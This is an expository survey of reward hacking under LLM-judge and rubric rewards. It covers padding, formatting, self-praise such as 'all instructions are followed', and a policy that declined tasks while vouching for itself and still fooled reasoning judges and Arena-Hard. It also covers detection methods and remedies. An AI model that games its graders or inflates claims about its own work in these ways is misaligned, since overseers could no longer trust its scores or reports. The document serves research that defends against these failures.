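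The reference graders were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with their majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three reference graders rejected.

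| Training judge | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points.

These shares cover only new credits, so they can also rise because real improvement has slowed. The reference graders' scores show that training with the weak judge did some harm. In medicine, their score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the same policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

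Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a multi-part criterion that the answer only partly met. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left without the required support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Broad, vague text can therefore earn credit meant for a precise statement. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly found that the reward models they tested favoured vague answers.

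Running three frontier models as reference graders is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it tracked the reference graders' score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop. But the new measure also relies on the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

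### Gaps in the rubric

To find out what the rubric had missed, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final policy from the strong-judge medical run. The three reference graders compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the graders' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, and the corresponding changes on HealthBench prompts.

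| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

All four runs followed this pattern, though the strong judge at least halved the fall in overall quality. Even in the best run, on science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the grader had no rubric.

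The average answer in the medical run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because the rubrics mostly reward including things. The team classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewards the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across successive versions of the policy answering the same prompt, meeting presence criteria correlated with length (0.53), but meeting absence criteria did not. By the covariance rule, the correlation with presence criteria is enough to make answers longer, even if no criterion mentions length.

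Formatting can earn points directly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints two rubrics from the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. One, for a question about rolling a die, gives points for having at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. The other, about an elbow injury in children, gives points for including a section with a particular title, using each of two names for the injury at least twice, and keeping the answer brief. A judge that applies these rubrics perfectly has to reward headings and repetition. In the medical run, though, the share of style criteria that the policy met rose by only 6 percentage points, so formatting probably added less to the reward than extra facts and disclaimers did.

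This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy on rubrics with more weight on errors and padding, and they ran each setting once. For grading without the rubric, they also told the grader to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which put the trained policy's style at a disadvantage. No people compared the answers, and some patients might prefer the fuller ones.

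The fall in correctness may also be mostly due to length. The rating scale counts false claims, so an answer three times as long gets a lower mark even if the same proportion of its claims are false. Meeting presence criteria correlated with the number of false claims (0.20) but not with the proportion (−0.01). The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the answers became bloated, but weaker evidence that a larger proportion of the policy's claims were false. An answer with more false claims can still do a patient more harm, even if the proportion is the same.

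The obvious fix is to give more weight to what an answer should leave out. This is easier with general criteria than with itemised ones, because nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing a policy might write. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) grades correctness and necessity alongside coverage of the rubric, and gives an answer full marks for necessity only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. By contrast, the instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* make conciseness an optional criterion, for cases where brevity matters.

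### Praise aimed at the grader

Rubric training has also produced a new kind of flattery. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes answers containing praise for the user's question or assurances of the answer's own quality. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found such assurances when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge sometimes took them as evidence that the instructions had been followed.

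He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and it must not be cut off. They also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. They write that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but support this with example answers, not counts.

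He and colleagues' reward formula may have helped too. It gives 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer meets six of eight equally weighted criteria, and self-praise leads the judge to credit the other two. If a ninth criterion forbids self-praise, a reward based on the share of criteria met still rises from 7/9 to 8/9. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the answer gets zero with or without the self-praise. In their tests, the policy trained with this rule met every criterion on 58.1% of prompts, against 53.6% for one trained on the share of criteria met and 51.4% for the starting model.

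*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge could still give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. It regrades those answers with a judge that must quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits the opportunity for such exploits by using fixed programmatic checks where possible and showing the judge only the context it needs for each criterion. Praise can't affect a program that counts words, but such a check can answer few questions about the quality of medical advice.

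### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit with Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. On average, dropping criteria leaves the direction of training roughly unchanged, but it adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. A template that satisfies "well organised" on every prompt no longer earns points for it at every step.

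They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader on separate benchmarks. The table gives the reference grader's percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | Best score | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
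| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point would give a developer a much better policy than continuing with dropout to step 600. Finding that point requires a reference grader, which cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge here, though a developer needs it only for occasional checks.

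Without dropout, the late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. This is an extreme form of the length and formatting exploits, and it arose under rubrics meant to reward content.

Most settings were run only once, and the largest gain in medicine, 3 points, disappeared when its setting was run again. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without, but a second run at the same dropout rate averaged 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, and dropout at one rate or the other also helped the smaller policies there.

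Some rubrics state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. The team therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two medical runs, so it is probably too high.

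The reference grader in these experiments also used rubrics, so its scores can show that a policy fooled the training judge less, but not that the answers became more concise or more accurate on points that no criterion covers.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system meant to close gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. A language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion while failing the task. A separate judge that doesn't see the rubric decides whether the answer is seriously flawed. If it is, another model revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if it lowers the bad answer's score and passes a review. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

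In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only whether the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until a repair added a check on location. Repairing one gap at a time can still leave others, since a check on location wouldn't catch a false claim about the city's population.

On pairs of answers where the better one was known, graders using the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer.

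The team then trained three policies on rubrics from each method. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policies trained on its rubrics improved by completing the task properly rather than by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. Their AlpacaEval results only partly support this. The table shows how many points each policy gained over its starting model.

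| Policy trained with RubricArmor | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.1 | 2.5 |

For two of the three policies, correcting for length removed at least half of the raw gain. Each policy also received only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128). In the 8-billion-parameter medical run of Yang, Guo and colleagues, quality began to fall only around step 240, so this test provides little evidence of how well the repaired rubrics would work in longer training.

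Qin and colleagues tested model-written rubrics on questions that the evidence can't settle. One question asked for a single probability, with no hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the supplied evidence gave none. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with 15 points for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for putting the probability of preventing infection at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

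Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks, and Claude Opus 5 wrote answers to exploit them. An attack succeeded if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. Success rates ranged from 8% against Opus's own rubrics to 26% against those of GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, they ranged from 36% to 98%. For three of the models, the team added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, but 22% to 49% of those 45 tasks remained exploitable.

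Rubrics based on the benchmark's own record of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited in 45 attempts. That is unsurprising, because the same record determines which answers count as dishonest. A developer training on new questions wouldn't have such a record. For one set of 45 attacks, the success rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on which model checked the answers for dishonesty. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a model in training normally has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The benchmark shows that exploitable rubrics are common on this kind of question, but not how often training would find the exploits.

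### Which old biases return?

Length is the exploit that most clearly persists under itemised rubrics, because they reward coverage. A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Formatting still earns credit when a rubric asks for headings or numbered sections, and a policy trained for too long against a weak judge produces empty templates. Responses now also flatter the grader, though explicit criteria against flattery seem to help. Even when judges check objective criteria, they can favour their own text, as GPT-5 did on code.

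A rubric can still favour confidence by rewarding an unhedged claim, as in the ivermectin case. It can also reward caution whether or not the answer needs it. In the strong-judge medical run, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 26% to 60%, the largest increase for any kind of criterion.

Rubrics are easier to inspect and repair than reward models, and some developers now update them during training, as *CARE* (2026) proposes. But a higher rubric score, even from a strong judge, is not enough to show that answers have improved. Developers should also have a reference grader, and preferably some people, compare a sample of answers without seeing the rubric.

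## Does a grader that reasons before scoring resist them?

Reasoning judges resist the simpler exploits better. A model that reasons before it judges is more accurate than the same model answering immediately, and padding or a false claim of majority support changes its verdicts less often. But these tests use fixed answers. When one team trained policies against reasoning judges, a policy won high scores from two strong judges without writing better answers.

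### How a judge learns to reason

A developer can use an ordinary reasoning model as a judge without further training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained their own in two stages. A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9 and wrote out its reasoning each time. Smaller models then learned to imitate both the reasoning and the score, from about 164,000 examples. In the second stage, each small model graded answers by itself and learned through GRPO, earning

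R = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where ŝ is its own score, s is the stronger model's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. Missing by one point costs about 0.01, and missing by five costs 0.31. An unusable score earns −1. In practice, the second stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly, which cut malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%. For comparison, the team trained other judges on the scores alone, so that they gave a number straight away.

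A judge that scores immediately must rely on what it can recognise in a single reading. Length, headings and a confident tone are easy to recognise, but finding an error in the fourth line of a calculation takes several steps. A judge that reasons in writing first can work through those steps and base its score on the result. This should help most when an answer contains something to check, and least when quality is a matter of taste.

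### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 79% to 90%, using less than twice the computation. This model, which has 4 billion parameters, gained about 19 points on both reasoning problems and hard chat comparisons, 3.5 points on safety, and only 1 point on ordinary chat. On safety, giving the judge a rubric without reasoning worked better than reasoning (95% against 88%). The smallest model scored below 50% on safety and hard chat, with or without reasoning.

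The team also altered the pairs and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict.

| Change to the pair | Verdict kept, reasoning off | Verdict kept, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Order swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Demographic identity stated | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 89.2% | 93.8% |
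| Source named, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Reasoning helped most against padding, though padding still changed about one verdict in six. Part of the improvement probably comes from the judge identifying the better answer more reliably, which reduces changed verdicts whatever the alteration. Reasoning also cut the share of verdicts changed by the irrelevant sentence, about volunteering at an animal shelter, from 11% to 6%, even though that sentence shouldn't appeal to any particular bias.

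The benefit also depends on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning and found gains mainly in maths and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures they examined, reasoning had led the judge to focus on irrelevant considerations.

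More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising gpt-oss-120b from minimal to maximum reasoning effort increased its agreement on which proofs pass from 72% to 84%, but quadrupling Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning left its agreement at 84%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that position bias in gpt-oss judges did not fall steadily as effort increased.

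Results for larger models are similarly mixed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. Across four sets of preference data, a false claim that most people favoured the worse answer lowered V3's accuracy by 32.5 points on average and R1's by 20.5. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason by default, lost only 7 points, so the choice of model mattered more than reasoning did. Reasoning judges also had a weakness of their own, in that they were more likely to choose the second of two answers when a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" came between them. On JudgeBiasBench, which includes a similar test, Zhou and colleagues found reasoning judges less biased overall, but length, position and attractive formatting remained problems for LLM judges in general.

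Developers can't rely on a judge's explanation to reveal a bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as dating from 2025 or 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points on one dataset, and the judges' explanations generally did not mention such shortcuts.

### Training policies against both kinds of judge

Liu and colleagues then used their judges as the only source of reward in GRPO. The judges were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters for those that did not reason and up to 8 billion for those that did. The researchers trained three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps, and used gpt-oss-120b as the reference grader on 1,000 new prompts.

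Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference grader rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the fall.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of judge size on grade-school maths, where an answer key can replace the reference grader. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 7-billion-parameter judge raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 66% to 78%, while accuracy stayed at 61%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 99% and accuracy fell to 43%. These judges answered yes or no without reasoning.

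The reference grader's scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores still fell, though less severely than without reasoning.

The table shows these outcomes and each judge's agreement with the reference grader on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

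| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed answers | Outcome by the reference grader's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
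| 8B, full reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference grader on fixed answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet training with the two judges had opposite outcomes. Rubrics written by the reference grader raised agreement to the highest level in the table but did not prevent reward hacking.

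### What the high scores rewarded

The rising scores were misleading. The team inspected 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently declined the task and vouched for its own answer, a more extreme form of the self-praise that appeared under rubrics. The judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulative answers, because early trials had produced some. The team then rewrote the instructions to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

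The exploit also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on its creative writing set, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by manipulating the judge. Those two scores include a correction for style. Without it, the policy won more than 95% of the time, so the correction removed only a small part of the exploit's effect.

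These policies were also reward hacking by any ordinary standard of quality, and the reference grader, gpt-oss-120b, did not detect it. That grader never scored the policies while they trained, but the judges that did were trained to imitate it closely, so an exploit that works on them will probably work on it too.

The judges that learned to reason without imitation support this explanation. Policies trained against them learned to score well with those judges but received low scores from the reference grader. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective reasoning judge needs access to the reference grader's reasoning. The same evidence suggests that judges trained to imitate that reasoning also picked up the reference grader's blind spots. GPT-4.1 was not used to train the judges, so at least some of the weakness extends beyond one model.

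### When two judges agree

Agreement between two graders is good evidence of quality only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose half of all answers are bad, and each grader approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, about 5% of the answers that both approve are bad. If they make the same errors, the figure is 18%, the same as with one grader. Training can raise it much further, because the policy learns to write whatever its grader approves. If the policy comes to write only bad answers that both graders approve, every approved answer is bad even though the graders always agree.

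Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges that is about 3.5, the figure they report, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never take it past 4.8. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Mixing model families, which helps against self-preference, therefore offers less protection than the number of judges suggests.

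Judges share false beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. Judges can also share tastes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges preferred stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, but only 58% of people's votes favored those stories. All five judge configurations strongly favored them, so comparing the judges with one another would not have revealed the disagreement with readers.

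### How far the result carries

The training experiment was synthetic, and its policies were small. One model supplied both the judges' training scores and the final evaluation, and the only human check was the team's own reading. The policies built on the two Qwen models did not match the Llama policy's results on Arena-Hard. The team tested a drift penalty only with non-reasoning judges, so a penalty might still block an exploit that took hundreds of steps to emerge. The exploit was also crude enough that anyone reading a few answers would notice it.

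Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond that design. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, describes reward hacking through self-praise during training. Its developers responded by basing part of the reward on a fixed, rule-based check.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, confirmed that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They compared a small reasoning model with a version further trained as a maths judge. The further-trained version was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The team had taught the starting policies several kinds of empty answer. In every main run, the first kind a policy exploited was the one with the highest product of how often the starting policy wrote it and how often the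 judge accepted it. An exploit that a policy rarely produces at first can therefore go undiscovered for a long time, which may be why the Llama policy's scores jumped so late.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tries a different remedy, in which two copies of the policy argue before a weaker judge. This gives each copy an incentive to expose the other's errors.

A reasoning judge is usually the better choice for comparing answers whose merits can be checked, if the policy hasn't trained against a similar judge. It isn't safe as the only reward in a long training run, and adding a second language model is weak protection. Developers should tie part of the reward to known answers where they can, and have people read samples of the policy's output, especially after its scores rise suddenly.

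## Can graders keep pace with the models they train?

A policy trained against a fixed grader usually improves for a while and then gets worse. Updating the grader during training can postpone the decline, but most tests of this have been short, and nearly all have used other language models to measure quality.

### How far optimisation helps

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of the decline. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the reference grader. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the reference grader's choices between answers. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the score the reference grader gave it.

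Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. Counting from the starting model's score, the reference grader's score followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. (It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

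Random error in the reward model explains why quality improves less than the proxy reward suggests. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy reward is a real gain in quality. But such noise never makes quality fall, which happens only when the policy moves beyond the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a policy that keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

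Gao and colleagues found that quality held up for longer with larger reward models. A larger policy did not exploit the grader faster. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both. That is mildly reassuring, though it rests on two sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a grader.

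*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the quality of the outputs. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

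Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the best achievable score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In a simplified setting, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, more optimisation can't raise the limit. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so doubling the comparisons supports roughly twice as many samples. The gain itself grows extremely slowly. With p = 0.5, doubling the limit that applies at 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

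Their experiments support the slow growth. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference grader. A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, whereas a straight line in M explained only about half. A curve in log M fitted nearly as well. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train any policies. Their proof assumes that the developer chose the comparisons without knowing which answers would matter. It therefore doesn't rule out larger gains from comparing the answers that a policy is currently writing.

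### Which bias does a policy find first?

Ordinary graders have many biases, which makes it hard to tell when a policy began to exploit any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a training environment with a bias of known size. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and answers with that feature earn an extra 0.5. Because CHERRL records the two scores separately, researchers can see when the policy starts to sacrifice rubric score for the bonus.

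The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on instruction-following prompts (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). In each run they planted one of four biases, in favour of particular words, friendly blessings, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. They counted exploitation as having begun when both the average bonus and the favoured feature's share of top-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well, and below 1 means it was less common.

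| Prompts | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
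| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

On each set of prompts, exploitation began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. In that case, training on the task spreads the feature before the bonus has much effect. But there were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common the feature was at the start. By the covariance rule, the bonus alone contributes 0.5 × p × (1 − p) to the initial push, where p is the share of answers with the feature. That is 0.08 for a feature in 20% of answers and 0.005 for one in 1%. The team suggests that rarity also explains why two runs showed no exploitation, one with the tone bias planted on VerInstruct and the other with the format bias planted on HealthBench.

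After finding a bias, a policy seemed to exploit it faster if the rewarded feature was easier to produce. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the policy produced only 66% of the time when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to the speed.

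Self-praise was the slowest bias to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. This kind of damage might not show up on an outside benchmark. The VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus lost 8 points on a strict test of instruction following, yet scored slightly above its starting model on Arena-Hard, which another language model judges.

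Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often that shortcut appears and narrows down the training step at which it took hold. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the gradual format run. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points, missed three of the six cases.

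The agent worked on complete logs after training finished, so these results don't show that it would have raised an alarm in time. The comparison also covers only the runs in which exploitation occurred, so it gives no false alarm rate. A developer could still use such an agent to choose which saved version of a policy to keep.

### Updating the grader during training

The oldest way to update a grader is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. The curve from Gao and colleagues predicts how much this should help. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is

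R = d (a − b · log d + b · log k).

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is b · d · log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as accurate on the current policy's answers as the first was on the starting model's, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula. Each extra round also requires new ratings.

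A rubric is easier to update because a language model can write new criteria without retraining. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) began with rubrics written by people. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to each prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, checked for signs of reward hacking, and turned its findings into about eight extra criteria.

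The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on AlpacaEval. The last two rows compare against answers from different earlier versions.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics, fixed | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| New criteria, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

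The fixed rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-controlled rate. The new criteria added another 8 or 9 raw points, but only 2 to 4 after the correction for length. So the updates produced some real improvement, but most of the apparent gain still came from longer answers. The new criteria may have encouraged the extra length. Of the 13 that o3-mini added for a question about a chemical synthesis, one called for a concise answer, but eight called for more material, such as a cost analysis and advice on scaling up.

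*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics. Its premise is that broad criteria stop being useful as a policy improves, because every answer meets them. The rubric writer is therefore given a group of the policy's current answers before it writes, and a separate model with fixed weights checks the answers against each criterion. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the writer's reward for that criterion is v(1 − v), weighted by the criterion's importance. The reward is zero when every answer meets the criterion and largest when half do.

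This reward favours rubrics that divide the answers, whether or not the better answers score higher. Reversing every verdict would leave the reward unchanged while making the worst answer score highest. The rubric writer therefore earns a second reward when its rubrics put a separate set of ranked answers in the right order. Leaving out this second reward lowered average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, so the rubric writer was apparently already fairly good at identifying which differences mattered.

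The table compares graders used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. RM-Bench measures a grader's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, and the GPU-hours are relative to training with simple rules instead of a grading model.

| Grader | RM-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 38.5 | 9.0 | – |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 67.7 | 50.6 | 15.3 | 2.2× |
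| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 85.2 | 35.2 | 10.3 | 2.4× |
| Fixed rubrics written by a 235B model | – | 58.5 | 15.7 | 2.5×, plus writing the rubrics |
| DynamicRubric, 8B | 69.8 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 3.0× |

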